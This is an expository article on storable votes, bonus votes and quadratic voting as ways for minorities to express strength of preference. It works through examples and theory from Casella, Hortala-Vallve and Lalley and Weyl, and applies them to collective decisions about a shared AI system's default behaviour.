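# Storable votes and quadratic voting: expressing strength of preference across many decisions of a shared AI

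## Intense minorities under majority rule, and what a vote budget changes

Storable votes and quadratic voting are voting rules for groups that face many yes-or-no decisions. Each person receives the same fixed budget of votes or credits and chooses how much of it to use on each decision. Someone who cares strongly about one decision can use more of the budget there and accept less influence elsewhere. Economists and legal scholars developed these rules with committees, referendums and legislatures in mind, in response to an old complaint that majority decisions reflect how many people are on each side but not how much they care. The complaint applies equally when an AI system serves many people who disagree about how it should behave.

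### Dahl's problem of intensity

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the complaint its standard form in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Suppose a bare majority slightly prefers one option, and a minority almost as large very strongly prefers the other. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote Dahl's remark that probably nobody would want majority rule in every such situation. The difficulty is writing a narrow enough exception. As Casella and Sanchez restate the problem in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, the few should get their way only when they care a great deal and the many hardly care. Dahl concluded that no realistic provision could do this, partly because intensity is hard to observe and partly because someone would have to decide when the exception applies.

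*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a town voting on whether to fund a park. Ten thousand residents value the park at $100 each, and 11,000 oppose the spending but would lose only $2 each from it. The majority blocks the park, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000.

A systematic minority cannot count on winning the next vote, as the people who lost the park might, because it has fewer members than its opponents on every decision, or nearly every one. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) imagine 100 citizens, 55 in group A and 45 in group B, who disagree about all three proposals before them. Each member of A gains 3, 2 and 1 from winning the first, second and third proposals; each member of B gains 1, 2 and 3. Majority rule gives all three to A. This lowers the total gain on the third proposal, where A's victory is worth 55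 and B's would have been worth 135. Even with a million proposals, A would still win every one, as if the members of B had no vote.

When groups take turns being in the minority, majority rule is no longer unfair, but it is still wasteful. Posner and Weyl describe projects that each bring 100 to two groups and cost a third group 300. A majority approves every project, so if the groups take turns losing, they all slowly become poorer.

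Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, and they give more weight to whether the losers will go on cooperating. They describe two couples deciding how to spend the rest of an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, while the fourth is tired and would resent doing anything except sitting and talking. Some theorists, they write, find it easy to say that the fourth should get his way. Kendall and Carey's doubt also applies to vote budgets, which give the same weight to a strong need and a strong wish to interfere with other people's lives. A group that wants to rule out some outcomes altogether therefore needs rights or other limits as well.

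### How anyone could tell who cares

In ancient Sparta, as Posner and Weyl recount, citizens voted by shouting, a crude method that let an intense minority drown out a half-hearted majority as long as the minority was not too small. Modern elections also carry some information about intensity. Hill (2022) argues that voters who care intensely show it by volunteering, contributing money and speaking out, and that candidates sometimes side with them against a larger but milder group because their votes are more certain. This depends on candidates who want votes, so it doesn't happen when a company polls its users and adopts the majority's answer.

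When a pollster asks people how strongly they feel about an issue, they can exaggerate without giving anything up. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) gives the example of party supporters who report strong feelings because the party line calls for them. Their answers look the same as those of people who would actually write letters or donate money over the issue. A fixed vote budget discourages this kind of exaggeration, because whatever people spend on an issue they care little about is unavailable for one that matters to them.

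*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) represents a person's preference on a decision as a number between −1 and 1. The sign shows whether the person is for or against, and the size shows the intensity, meaning how much the person gains from getting their way. Cavaillé and colleagues use a similar number but tie it to behaviour, so that a larger number means the person is more likely to take action that requires some sacrifice. Welfare is the total value that everyone affected gets from the outcomes.

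That sum assumes a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's, and no voting rule supplies one. A budget shows how someone ranks and weighs their own concerns, but not whether their top concern matters more to them than another person's top concern does to that person. Cavaillé and colleagues raise this doubt about two respondents who each spend nine credits on the same proposal. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, deal with it by stipulating that if society regards the distribution of credits as fair, for instance because everyone has the same number, the group should maximise value measured in credits. One can reasonably disagree, but equal budgets at least stop people from gaining influence by claiming to care more about everything.

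### The two rules

Under storable votes, a person can cast several votes on one decision, each counting equally, and save the rest for other decisions. The side with more votes wins, even if it has fewer voters. In Casella's original version, committee members receive one new vote at each meeting and may save it for later. The simplest form is the bonus vote, in which everyone has one regular vote on every decision plus one extra vote to use on any one of them.

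Under quadratic voting, casting x votes on a decision costs x² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. The side with more votes wins. Posner and Weyl proposed a version in which people buy votes with money and the proceeds go back to all voters in equal shares. Lalley and Weyl instead give each voter a vote budget, a stock of "voice credits" to spend over many decisions. If everyone gets the same stock, wealth buys no extra influence.

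### Five people and three decisions

Suppose five people face three decisions, and three of them disagree with the other two. Each of the three gains 1 from winning any decision, while each of the two gains 4 from winning the first and nothing from the others. Under majority rule, the three win the first decision, for a total gain of 3. If the two had won it, the total gain would have been 8.

Suppose everyone now has three storable votes. The three care equally about all the decisions, so we can assume they each cast one vote per decision. The two put all their votes on the first decision and win it by 6 votes to 3. Under quadratic voting with three credits each, the two can each cast only √3 votes, or about 1.73, on that decision. Together they cast about 3.46 votes against 3 and narrowly win again.

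| Rule for the first decision | Votes of the three | Votes of the two | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Storable votes | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Quadratic voting | 3 | 3.46 | 8 |

The three still win the second and third decisions, worth 3 each, so total welfare rises from 9 under majority rule to 14 under either budget. Casella and Sanchez put such totals in context with the share of surplus, (W − R) / (W* − R), where W is welfare under a voting rule, R is expected welfare when a coin toss settles every decision, and W* is the highest welfare possible. In this example R is 8.5 and W* is 14, so majority rule captures 0.5 of a possible 5.5, or about 9%, and both budgets capture all of it. This result also doesn't depend on the two people having larger total gains. If we shrink their gains from 4 to 3, so that everyone's gains add up to the same total, the first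 decision is still worth 6 to them and 3 to their opponents.

This outcome depends on the assumption that the three spread their votes evenly. They hold nine storable votes between them. If they guessed what the two were planning, they could put seven votes on the first decision and one on each of the others, and win all three. Under quadratic voting an even smaller shift would be enough, since 1.4 credits each on the first decision would give them about 3.55 votes in total. Casella and colleagues treat the majority's power to overrule as a safeguard, because it should confine minority victories to decisions where the minority's feelings are strong and the majority's are weak. The safeguard works as intended only if the majority uses more votes on the decisions it cares more about. Whether it does depends on what each side expects of the other, which is a question for equilibrium theory.

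### Cumulative voting and vote trading

Cumulative voting is an older practice that resembles a vote budget. It also gives each voter several votes to spread or concentrate, but it applies to one election with several seats. Courts in the United States have recommended it as a remedy for unfair representation in local elections. A group that makes up a fifth of the voters can put all its votes on one candidate and get that candidate onto a council, but the new member may then be outvoted on every decision. Storable votes apply to the council's decisions, each with two options, which may arrive over time. Voters then have to choose how many votes to use without knowing what will come up later, while tracking how many votes the others have left.

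In vote trading, one voter supports another on the road in return for support on the school. This can express intensity too, but Casella points out that traders must find each other, compete with other offers and rely on promises, and that people who find no partner lose influence. With a vote budget, each person acts alone, and anyone who uses many votes on one decision automatically leaves the others with more influence elsewhere. In the example with 55 and 45 citizens, the systematic minority has nothing to offer the members of group A, who already win everything. Any change that lets the minority win even once makes every member of A worse off on that proposal, so Casella and colleagues conclude that it has to come from an explicit rule.

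### The decisions of a shared AI

A shared AI is an AI system whose behaviour or decisions affect many people who disagree about them. Examples include a chatbot with millions of users and a program that a city uses to allocate public housing. Letting each user adjust the system to their own preferences resolves some disagreements, but others remain because the system can have only one default or because one person's gain is another's loss.

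One example is how an assistant should answer contested political questions by default. When a user asks about abortion, the assistant could set out the main positions and stop there, or also say which arguments it finds stronger. The same choice comes up for immigration, gun control, religious education and dozens of other topics, and the best answer may differ between them. A religious minority might be on the losing side of nearly every vote on these topics while caring intensely about two or three. If the developer adopts the majority's answer on each topic, that minority is in the position of group B.

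Another example is a charity that uses an AI system to rank recipients of aid. Its donors, volunteers and recipients have to decide whether a long journey should lower a recipient's place in the queue, how much household size should matter, and whether people who have gone longest without help should come first. For most participants, distance may be a minor matter of fuel costs, but for people in outlying villages it may determine whether any food arrives. The charity will revisit its ranking rule as needs change, so participants will vote repeatedly, and a vote budget lets the villagers give up influence on other questions in order to win on distance.

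In both cases, somebody has to break the system's behaviour into separate decisions, word them and put them in order. This agenda control matters more under a vote budget than under ordinary voting, because the value of a vote depends on what else is on the list. If a developer leaves out the topics a minority cares about most, the minority's saved votes are worth little.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

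Mathematical theory can show that a minority will sometimes win, or that welfare will rise, if voters have certain preferences and act on them rationally, but it cannot show that any actual group meets these conditions. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the theory assumes. The experimenter creates participants' preferences artificially, by paying them according to the outcomes, and so knows exactly what each decision is worth to each of them and can easily calculate welfare.

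Surveys start from people's actual preferences. Casella and Sanchez, for example, recruited 647 Californians and asked them about four propositions then in preparation for the state ballot. A single survey yields only one set of outcomes for each voting rule, so they drew new electorates from their respondents 10,000 times and measured how often a minority won and how welfare changed. Such simulations can estimate how a rule would perform across many similar electorates, but any flaws in the sample or in people's reports of what matters to them carry over to the estimates.

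Real use of vote budgets in legislatures and online communities shows whether people can work with them when something is at stake, and how they try to exploit them. It seldom shows what participants would have gained under another rule, because nobody measured the strength of their preferences separately. Trials in which people vote on how an AI should behave come closest to the decisions of a shared AI. They can show where people spend their credits on such questions, but it would take more than one round of voting to learn whether a minority would save its votes for later decisions, or whether the majority would learn to block the minority.

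## The theory of storable votes

Casella designed storable votes with the European Union in mind. Majority voting would let the member states decide faster, but integration could break down if majorities kept overriding what individual countries cared about most. Casella wanted a country to have more influence when its fundamental interests were at stake, in exchange for less influence over other decisions. Monetary payments could serve the same purpose, but Casella ruled them out in an earlier version of the paper because richer members would gain more power.

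In the model, a committee votes yes or no on one proposal at each of a fixed number of meetings. Casella's example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which votes on whether to change interest rates. Before each vote, members learn their own preference, a number between −1 and 1, but they don't know other members' preferences or their own future ones. All preferences are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so members are as likely to favor a proposal as to oppose it, and the average strength of feeling is the same on both sides. Casella concedes that independence is not an ideal assumption for central bankers, who respond to some of the same economic news.

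Members can save the one vote they receive at each meeting, but they cannot borrow from later meetings. Everyone knows how many votes the others hold. If the votes are tied, the committee counts the opinions of members who cast none, and if those are tied too, it tosses a coin. To each member, a proposal that passes is worth their preference number, which may be negative, and one that fails is worth zero. On this scale, deciding everything by coin toss is worth zero on average.

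### Two voters and two meetings

In the smallest version, two voters meet twice. At the second meeting they have nothing to save for, so both cast all the votes they hold. Their only real choice is whether to cast or keep their one vote at the first meeting.

The voter who casts more votes always wins, and the other wins only when the two agree, which happens half the time. If they cast equal numbers, each wins with probability 3/4, because they agree half the time and a coin toss decides when they disagree. Casting the vote at the first meeting therefore raises a voter's chance of winning there by 1/4 whatever the other does, from 3/4 to 1 if the other saves theirs and from 1/2 to 3/4 if the other casts theirs. Saving the vote raises the chance of winning at the second meeting by the same amount.

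The voter should therefore cast the vote today only if today's intensity is higher than the intensity they expect next time. If all intensities between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the voter does not discount the future, the threshold is 1/2. A voter who cares less about the future sets a lower threshold and votes today more often.

If both voters use a threshold α and intensities are uniform, Casella's formula for the expected value of the two meetings to each voter simplifies to

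0.25 + α(1 − α)/8.

The value is 0.25 without storage and about 0.281 with storage at the equilibrium threshold of 1/2. It would be 1/3 if the committee always sided with whoever cared more. Storage thus raises the share of the possible surplus achieved from 75% to about 84%.

The gain comes entirely from the first meeting. Without storage, each voter wins there with probability 3/4, however much they care. With a threshold of 1/2, voters win with probability 7/8 when their intensity is above 1/2 and 5/8 when it is below. The average is still 3/4, but voters now win more often when winning is worth more to them. At the second meeting, each voter is equally likely to have more votes than the other or fewer, so the expected value there does not change.

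This also explains why the voters don't have to find the right threshold. Any common threshold between 0 and 1 leaves the average chance of winning at 3/4 and moves some of that chance from weak preferences to strong ones. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the value is still 0.27. If voters do not discount the future, each gains from using any threshold between 0 and 1, even if the other voter uses a different one.

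Casella proves that, with two voters, storage raises expected welfare over any number of meetings and for any continuous distribution of intensities. In a longer series, one voter may run low on votes and stay weak for several meetings. But each voter is as likely to be ahead as behind, and Casella shows that the average value of the two positions is never lower than the value without storage.

### Why three voters can do worse

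Casella proves that, for committees of any size, an equilibrium exists and that in equilibrium members never cast fewer votes on a decision when they care more about it. The effect on welfare is less certain. With two meetings and uniformly distributed preference intensities, storing votes raises expected welfare for every committee size except three and five.

Suppose that in a committee of three, two members vote at the first meeting and the third saves. At the second meeting, the third member has two votes and the others have one each. If the other two both disagree with the third, the vote is tied, and the third wins half the time. That win doesn't reflect stronger feelings, since everyone casts all their votes at the last meeting. The average member's chance of winning at that meeting falls from 3/4 to 17/24, or about 71%. A committee of two never overrides a larger side, because any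 disagreement is one against one, but in a committee of three the lone member's stronger feelings have to outweigh those of two people.

Casella expects gains if the committee is large enough, preferences are not too polarised, or the series of meetings is long enough. "Polarised" here means that most intensities are close to the maximum, not that the committee is split into two camps. People who care intensely about everything gain little by moving votes between decisions. A long series helps because leftover votes, which members cast at the end regardless of intensity, affect a smaller part of the total.

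Casella draws these conditions from numerical examples and does not present them as a theorem. The examples for longer series cover only committees of three. When intensities clustered more around zero than in a uniform distribution, storing votes raised welfare once the series was long enough. With uniform intensities, it still did slightly worse than ordinary voting in the longest series Casella calculated, although the gap shrank as the series grew.

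Storing votes also does not achieve the highest possible welfare. When one member casts extra votes, this changes the chance that one more vote from another member would change the outcome. Casella points out that members have no reason to consider this effect on others.

### Voting on everything at once

Hortala-Vallve independently developed a rule very similar to storable votes, called qualitative voting. In *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007), people know all the issues and their own preferences in advance, and distribute a fixed number of votes across all the issues at once. One example is a couple planning an evening out. Anna wants Italian food and a horror film, and cares more about the food. John wants Japanese food and a comedy, and cares more about the film. Ordinary voting produces two ties. If both put all their votes on the issue they care more about, they eat Italian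 food and watch a comedy.

For two voters and two issues, with each intensity equally likely to be high or low, Hortala-Vallve proves that no other rule yields higher expected welfare than this one while treating people and issues equally and giving people no reason to misreport their preferences. Even this rule has to treat someone who cares a lot about both issues the same as someone who cares little about both, because the second person could imitate the first. The same limit on comparing people applies to every vote budget.

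With three voters, the result holds only if strong and weak intensities are far enough apart and tied votes go to the side with more people. If a coin toss settles ties instead, ordinary majority rule does better. In another equilibrium, everyone splits their votes evenly and the outcomes are the same as under majority rule.

### When the same side is always outnumbered

Casella's original committee has no permanent losers, because each member is equally likely to be on either side of every proposal. In their work on systematic minorities, Casella and colleagues instead assume that every member of the minority favours every proposal and every member of the majority opposes it. Everybody knows this, but nobody knows how strongly the other group feels about each proposal. Intensities in both groups come from the same distribution, so neither group cares more on average. Everyone has one regular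 vote per proposal and a stock of bonus votes to add where they like.

The simplest case has two proposals, two bonus votes per person and uniform intensities. Suppose three people face two, and members of the same group always feel equally strongly. In the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues describe, each group casts more votes on the first proposal if its intensity is above 1/2:

| First proposal | Majority cares little (5 votes) | Majority cares much (7 votes) |
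|---|---|---|
| Minority cares little (2 votes) | Majority wins | Majority wins |
| Minority cares much (6 votes) | Minority wins | Majority wins |

The minority wins only when it cares strongly about a proposal and the majority cares little. The majority has 12 votes and the minority has 8, so the majority can cast fewer votes on a proposal it cares little about and still outvote the minority on one it cares about strongly. When the minority wins, its two members gain 0.75 each on average, and the majority's three members lose 0.25 each.

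At the second proposal, both groups cast all their remaining votes. The minority again wins a quarter of the time, but these wins depend on how many votes each group saved rather than how strongly it feels about this proposal, so on average they lower welfare. Over both proposals, expected welfare is 3 under majority rule and about 3.06 with storable votes, so the gain on the first proposal slightly exceeds the loss on the second.

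Suppose instead that members of the same group differ in how strongly they feel. Each of the five people then casts three votes on the first proposal if their own intensity is above 1/2 and one vote otherwise. The minority wins each proposal with probability 3/16, and expected welfare falls slightly, to about 2.97. Members of the minority now sometimes use their bonus votes on different proposals, so the group's votes reflect its total intensity less accurately.

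Casella and colleagues prove more generally that if there are more proposals than members of the majority, a large enough stock of bonus votes ensures that the minority wins some of the time in every equilibrium. To be certain of winning everything, the majority would have to spread its votes over all the proposals, and then even a single minority member could outvote it on one of them by concentrating votes there. Having more proposals than majority members is not necessary for this result, as the example with two proposals shows. They also prove that if all members of a group share the same intensity, and the minority has at least three members and is more than half the size of the majority, some stock of bonus votes has an equilibrium with higher expected welfare than majority rule.

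In very large groups, the welfare gain from storable votes depends on whether people on the same side feel strongly about the same proposals. If their intensities are independent, the average intensity on each side is nearly the same for every proposal, so the minority as a whole never cares much more than the majority about any decision. Protecting the minority can then be fair, but it does not raise welfare. If intensities are correlated within each group, storable votes still raise welfare. With two proposals and groups of almost equal size, they capture 3/8 of the surplus, while majority rule captures almost none.

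### The guessing game

A majority that can guess where the minority will put its votes can block it, as in the earlier example of five people and three decisions. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, study this problem by assuming that every issue matters equally to everyone. Each person has as many votes as there are issues and places them all at the same time. Because intensities don't differ, each side only has to guess where the other will put its votes, and the minority tries to concentrate its own where the majority has few.

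A contest between two groups using storable votes resembles the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. Each commander has to choose at random, because an opponent who knew the plan could exploit it. In the voting version, no commander directs either group. Each voter decides alone where to use a few votes, and members of the same group may fail to coordinate.

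Suppose a majority of three and a minority of two disagree on four issues, and everyone has four votes. In one equilibrium, each majority member casts one vote on every issue, while each minority member picks two issues at random and casts two votes on each. The minority wins an issue, by four votes to three, only when both its members pick it. This happens a quarter of the time, so the minority wins a quarter of the issues on average. If the majority has four members instead, the minority members each do better to put all four votes on one random issue, and they still win a quarter on average.

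With such bad luck, the minority may win nothing in a particular round. On average, however, it still wins some issues even when voters make many mistakes. Casella and colleagues prove that if minority members choose their issues at random and concentrate their votes enough, though not necessarily to the same degree, they win some of the time even against a majority that coordinates perfectly. With four issues, ten people in the majority and seven in the minority, minority members who each put all their votes on one random issue win 20% of the issues if the majority responds optimally and 28% if it casts its votes at random. With six people in the minority, the figures are 14% and 21%.

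The guarantee holds only if the minority has at least as many votes in total as the majority would cast on each issue if it spread its votes evenly. With K issues, this means the minority must make up at least 1/(K + 1) of the group, which is a fifth for four issues and a tenth for nine. Close to this limit, an uncoordinated minority would hardly ever win, because nearly all its members would have to pick the same issue by chance.

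The drawback of random choice is that the minority wins on arbitrary issues rather than on those it cares about most. In this model all issues are equally important, so every minority victory takes more from the majority than it gives to the minority. Casella and colleagues therefore defend these victories on grounds of fairness, using a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people who rarely win. A real minority with one well-known priority faces a harder choice, because placing its votes there shows how strongly it feels but also makes it predictable. The welfare gains in the earlier model depend on the majority either not knowing how strongly the minority feels or preferring to use its votes elsewhere.

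### One bonus vote for large electorates

Voters could not realistically predict where several million other people will put their votes, or track how many votes everyone has left. For large electorates, Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, recommend the bonus vote, which requires people to choose only where to put one extra vote. If intensities on all proposals come from the same distribution and are symmetric between supporters and opponents, then in the only equilibrium each voter puts the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most.

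The bonus vote has a cost as well as a benefit. It helps voters on their top proposal, but other people's bonus votes make the totals more variable, and this lowers the pivotality of each regular vote. Casella and Gelman compare the two effects through the ratio

ω = (kE + θH) / (E√(k² + kθ² + 2kθ)).

Here k is the number of proposals, θ is the value of a bonus vote measured in regular votes, E is the average intensity, and H is the expected intensity of a voter's top proposal. The ratio ω is the bonus vote's improvement over coin tosses divided by majority rule's improvement over coin tosses, so the bonus vote is better when ω is above 1.

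Suppose there are three proposals, intensities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each voter has a bonus vote worth one regular vote. On each proposal, a third of the voters cast two votes and the rest cast one. This doubles the variance of the vote total, so the chance that a single vote is decisive falls to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its level under majority rule. Voters cast two votes on their top proposal, so their influence on it rises to about 141% of that level. The top proposal has an expected intensity of 0.75, and the other two add up to 0.75. Weighting these by influence gives 0.75 × 1.41 + 0.75 × 0.71, or about 1.59, compared with 1.5 under majority rule. This 6% improvement is the largest possible for uniform intensities.

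A larger bonus would add more variability. With five proposals and uniformly distributed intensities, the bonus vote must be worth less than three regular votes, or majority rule does better. If most people care strongly about everything, the best value is lower still, because the top proposal then matters only slightly more than the others. Casella and Gelman suggest choosing a small value if nobody knows the distribution of intensities. When the number of people who will support each proposal is also uncertain, they find that the bonus vote raises expected welfare whatever its value.

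In a large electorate, however, this 6% applies to a very small number. If 10,000 people are each as likely to be for a proposal as against it, majority rule gives a voter a chance of winning only about 0.4 percentage points higher than a coin toss would. As the electorate grows, the bonus vote's absolute advantage shrinks toward zero, as long as supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average.

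The case for bonus votes is much stronger when one side cares more. Suppose the electorate is evenly split, which Casella and Gelman take to be typical of California's ballot propositions, but supporters have an average intensity of 0.6 and opponents 0.4. Under majority rule, each side is equally likely to win. If supporters use more of the bonus votes, they win almost certainly in a large electorate, and expected welfare is 20% higher than under majority rule. Casella and Gelman prove that supporters will use more of them if the whole distribution of their intensities is shifted upward relative to opponents'. In simulations without that condition, they found exceptions, but only in a small range of cases.

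If a bonus vote is worth one regular vote, a group can at most double its votes on a proposal. A minority with less than a third of the electorate therefore cannot win, even if all its members cast their bonus votes on the same proposal and nobody in the majority does. If there are three proposals and a third of the majority also cast their bonus votes on that proposal, the minority needs more than 40% of the electorate. With more proposals, the majority's bonus votes are likely to be spread more thinly, and the share that the minority needs falls towards a third. A full budget of storable votes has no such fixed minimum, because each person has more votes to concentrate when there are more proposals.

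### Do voters pile everything on one issue?

In large electorates, storable votes are largely open to the objection that people will put their whole budget on one issue, so that their votes show which issue matters most to them but not how much the others matter. Casella and Gelman consider votes on more than two proposals, where each voter has regular votes and some bonus votes that can be combined freely. The number of bonus votes is one less than the number of proposals. If voters take any account of how strongly they feel, the only equilibrium is for everyone to put all their bonus votes on the proposal they care about most. One person's votes are too few to change how close a contest is likely to be, so a fourth vote on a proposal is worth as much as the first, and each vote does the most good on the proposal the voter cares about most.

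Whether this lowers welfare depends on how many votes people can cast on one proposal. With uniform intensities and three proposals, casting two bonus votes on the same proposal still does better than majority rule. With five proposals, voters would cast four bonus votes on the same proposal, which exceeds the limit of three, so majority rule would do better. The regular votes that everyone casts on each proposal reduce this effect. If voters had no regular votes and put their entire budget on their favourite of three proposals, the formula implies that the improvement over coin tosses would be about 13% smaller than under majority rule. Casella and Gelman therefore prefer a single bonus vote, which reveals the same information without giving it too much weight.

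Small committees behave differently, because a few votes can change the outcome and any more may be wasted. In the example with three people against two, the majority splits its 12 votes into five and seven. Concentrating votes on one issue can still be the best choice. In Hortala-Vallve's case of two voters and two issues, showing which issue matters more to each voter is enough to reach the best available result.

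Casella and Gelman show that in equilibrium in their symmetric model, voters will not all put their bonus votes on the same proposal, where the votes would cancel out. If everyone else did, people who care more about another proposal would gain by moving theirs. A proposal that generally arouses stronger feelings attracts more bonus votes, but each has less effect there. In one example with two proposals, 59% of voters put the bonus vote on the more important one, and people choose the other if they care at least 89% as much about it. The bonus vote can still raise welfare if people ignore this difference in effect and choose the proposal that matters most to them.

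To learn more than which proposal each person cares about most, the organisers could hand out bonus votes of different sizes and forbid people to combine them, much like a mechanism by Jackson and Sonnenschein. With three proposals, for instance, voters would add two votes to their top proposal, one to the next and none to the last. Casella and Gelman calculate that, if intensities are uniformly distributed, this improves on majority rule by 8% with three proposals and 11% with five, compared with 6% and 5% for a single bonus vote. But the best sizes depend on how intensities are distributed, which the organisers would have to know in advance. Quadratic voting also discourages people from concentrating their votes, by making each additional vote on the same issue cost more than the last.

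## The theory of quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, casting x votes on a decision costs x² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. This steady rise should lead people to cast votes in proportion to how much they care about each decision.

### Why votes cost their square

Suppose people buy votes with money, and each vote has a 1% chance of changing the outcome. One more vote is worth $10 to someone who would gain $1,000 if their side won. They will buy a fifth vote, which costs $9, but not a sixth, which costs $11. Someone who would gain $200 values a vote at $2 and buys only one. The first person has five times as much at stake and buys five times as many votes.

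If people can also buy fractions of votes, a person who gains u from winning and faces pivotality p chooses the number of votes x that maximises pux − x². At the best choice, the benefit of slightly more voting, pu, equals its cost, 2x, so

x = pu/2.

If p is the same for everyone, each side's votes are proportional to its members' total gains, and the side with more to gain wins. In the park example, supporters would gain $1,000,000 in total and opponents would lose $22,000, so the supporters would buy about 45 times as many votes. This works without voters knowing each other's preferences, as long as they agree on how likely a vote is to matter.

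With other prices, votes are no longer proportional to u. If x votes cost x to the power a, people buy votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(a − 1). The table shows how many opponents who each gain 1 it takes to match one person who gains 4, which should be four.

| Power a | Opponents needed to match one person |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,048,576 |
| 1.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| Very large | 1 |

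When the power is close to 1, the person who cares most decides everything. When it is very large, everyone buys about one vote, which amounts to majority rule. Lalley and Weyl prove that if all voters agree on p, only a quadratic price ensures that the side with more to gain wins, whatever the gains and the number of voters.

A constant price per vote is the extreme case. If every vote costs $5, someone who values a vote at $10 will keep buying until another is unlikely to change anything, while people who value a vote at less than $5 buy none. Lalley and Weyl say that storable votes have the same fault, because each vote uses one unit of the budget. This overstates the similarity when budgets are equal. Voters in a large electorate may put all their storable votes on one decision, but nobody can use more than their allotment, so the person who cares most cannot outbid everyone else.

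Economists had used quadratic prices before. Lalley and Weyl (2018) recount in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that Groves and Ledyard suggested them for choosing how much of a public good to provide, and that Hylland and Zeckhauser gave an early version of the argument from proportional votes. Weyl later adapted the idea to decisions with two options.

### Rare extremists

The argument above assumes that pivotality is the same for everyone, but Lalley and Weyl show that in equilibrium it is not. In their model, N people buy votes with money on one decision with two options. Their gains are independent draws from the same distribution, which covers every value between a minimum and a maximum. Everyone knows the distribution and their own gain, but not anyone else's. Voters care only about their expected gain minus what they pay. For mathematical convenience, the model treats a near-tie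 as a compromise between the two options.

If the two sides have the same amount to gain on average, voters in a large electorate buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their gains. Each person buys fewer votes as the electorate grows, because a tie becomes less likely. But smaller purchases keep the totals closer together, which makes a tie more likely. The number of votes per person therefore falls only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the electorate's size, so it halves when the electorate grows 16-fold.

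More often, one side has more to gain overall. In a large electorate, that side would be almost certain to win if everyone voted in proportion to their gains. A single vote would then have almost no chance of changing the result, so people would buy only tiny fractions of votes. But if everyone did that, a single determined opponent could buy enough votes to win for very little.

In equilibrium, the stronger side leads by enough that only the most extreme opponents would find it worthwhile to buy the election. If reversing the outcome were worth $10,000 to the most extreme opponent possible, that person would buy up to 100 votes, which cost $10,000. The lead therefore has to be about 100 votes, whether the electorate has ten thousand members or ten million. With a million voters, that averages one ten-thousandth of a vote per person. Nearly everyone still buys votes in proportion to what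 they stand to gain, but an opponent whose loss is extremely close to the maximum buys about 100 votes and brings the result to a tie or just past it. This extremist has a much higher chance of changing the outcome than anyone else, because the extremist's own purchase has made the contest close.

The small risk of an extremist gives everyone else a reason to vote. With N voters, the chance that any particular voter is an extremist falls in proportion to 1/N², so the chance that the electorate contains one falls in proportion to 1/N. If there is no extremist, the side with more to gain almost certainly wins. Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, when the decision always goes the right way, to 1, when it always goes the wrong way. They prove that inefficiency approaches 0 as the electorate grows. It also does so if near-ties lead to compromises so gradual that nobody gains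 from acting as an extremist.

The proof covers only very large electorates. For smaller groups, Lalley and Weyl cite numerical calculations in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible welfare, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it.

### When voters know less or make mistakes

*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) relaxes several of these assumptions, using approximations instead of full proofs. Weyl is at least 90% confident in some results and about 75% confident in others. Extremists are a greater danger if there is no limit to how much a person can gain or lose. In one case where extreme values are fairly common, inefficiency falls only in proportion to 1/√N.

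Voters may also be unsure which side has more to gain, and each then judges other people's preferences partly from their own. Supporters of the likely loser therefore expect a closer contest than their opponents do, so they buy more votes for the same gain. In Weyl's examples, this causes an inefficiency of at most 5%. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, inefficiency is 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under majority rule. But when preferences are symmetric around their average, majority rule makes no mistakes in a large electorate, while quadratic voting still makes some.

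Errors about pivotality matter more. Suppose the two sides are evenly balanced and people misjudge their chance of changing the outcome, with a standard deviation of s times the average estimate. According to Weyl, inefficiency in a large electorate then approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²)).

With s = 1, the inefficiency is about 15%. Majority rule has an inefficiency of about 10% if gains follow a normal distribution, so the formula implies that quadratic voting does worse than majority rule when s is above about 0.76. If one side clearly has more to gain, errors unrelated to people's preferences largely cancel out. Overestimates can help, because they lead people to buy more votes, which makes the election more expensive for an extremist. Laboratory experiments can measure how large these errors are.

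Errors that do depend on people's preferences are more dangerous. If a campaign convinces only its own supporters that every vote is crucial, they will buy more votes than their gains justify, and their side may win even if the other side has more to gain.

### A fixed budget of credits

Giving voters equal budgets of credits changes the problem they face. Unlike dollars, credits can only be spent on votes, so voters have to work out which decisions their credits will do the most good on.

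Suppose a voter has B credits for several yes-or-no decisions, all taken at once. On decision k, they gain u_k from winning and face pivotality p_k. If they already have x_k votes there, one more credit buys about 1/(2x_k) of a vote, which is worth p_k u_k/(2x_k) to them. At the best choice, this amount is the same for every decision, since otherwise they could gain by moving credits. Votes are therefore proportional to p_k u_k. Because the squares of the votes have to add up to B,

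x_k = √B × p_k u_k / √S,

where S is the sum of (p_j u_j)² over all the decisions j.

Suppose a voter has 100 credits and gains 8 from winning one decision, 6 from winning another and nothing from the rest. If a vote is equally likely to change either outcome, the voter casts 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, using 64 and 36 credits. With storable votes in a large electorate, the same voter would put all their votes on the first. Quadratic voting therefore also shows how much more a voter's top priority matters to them than the next one.

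Like any vote budget, it still does not show whether one person cares more than another. A voter who gains 80 and 60 from the two decisions also casts 8 and 6 votes, and so does a voter who gains 0.8 and 0.6. When people buy votes with money, the dollar provides a common scale, although not necessarily a fair one.

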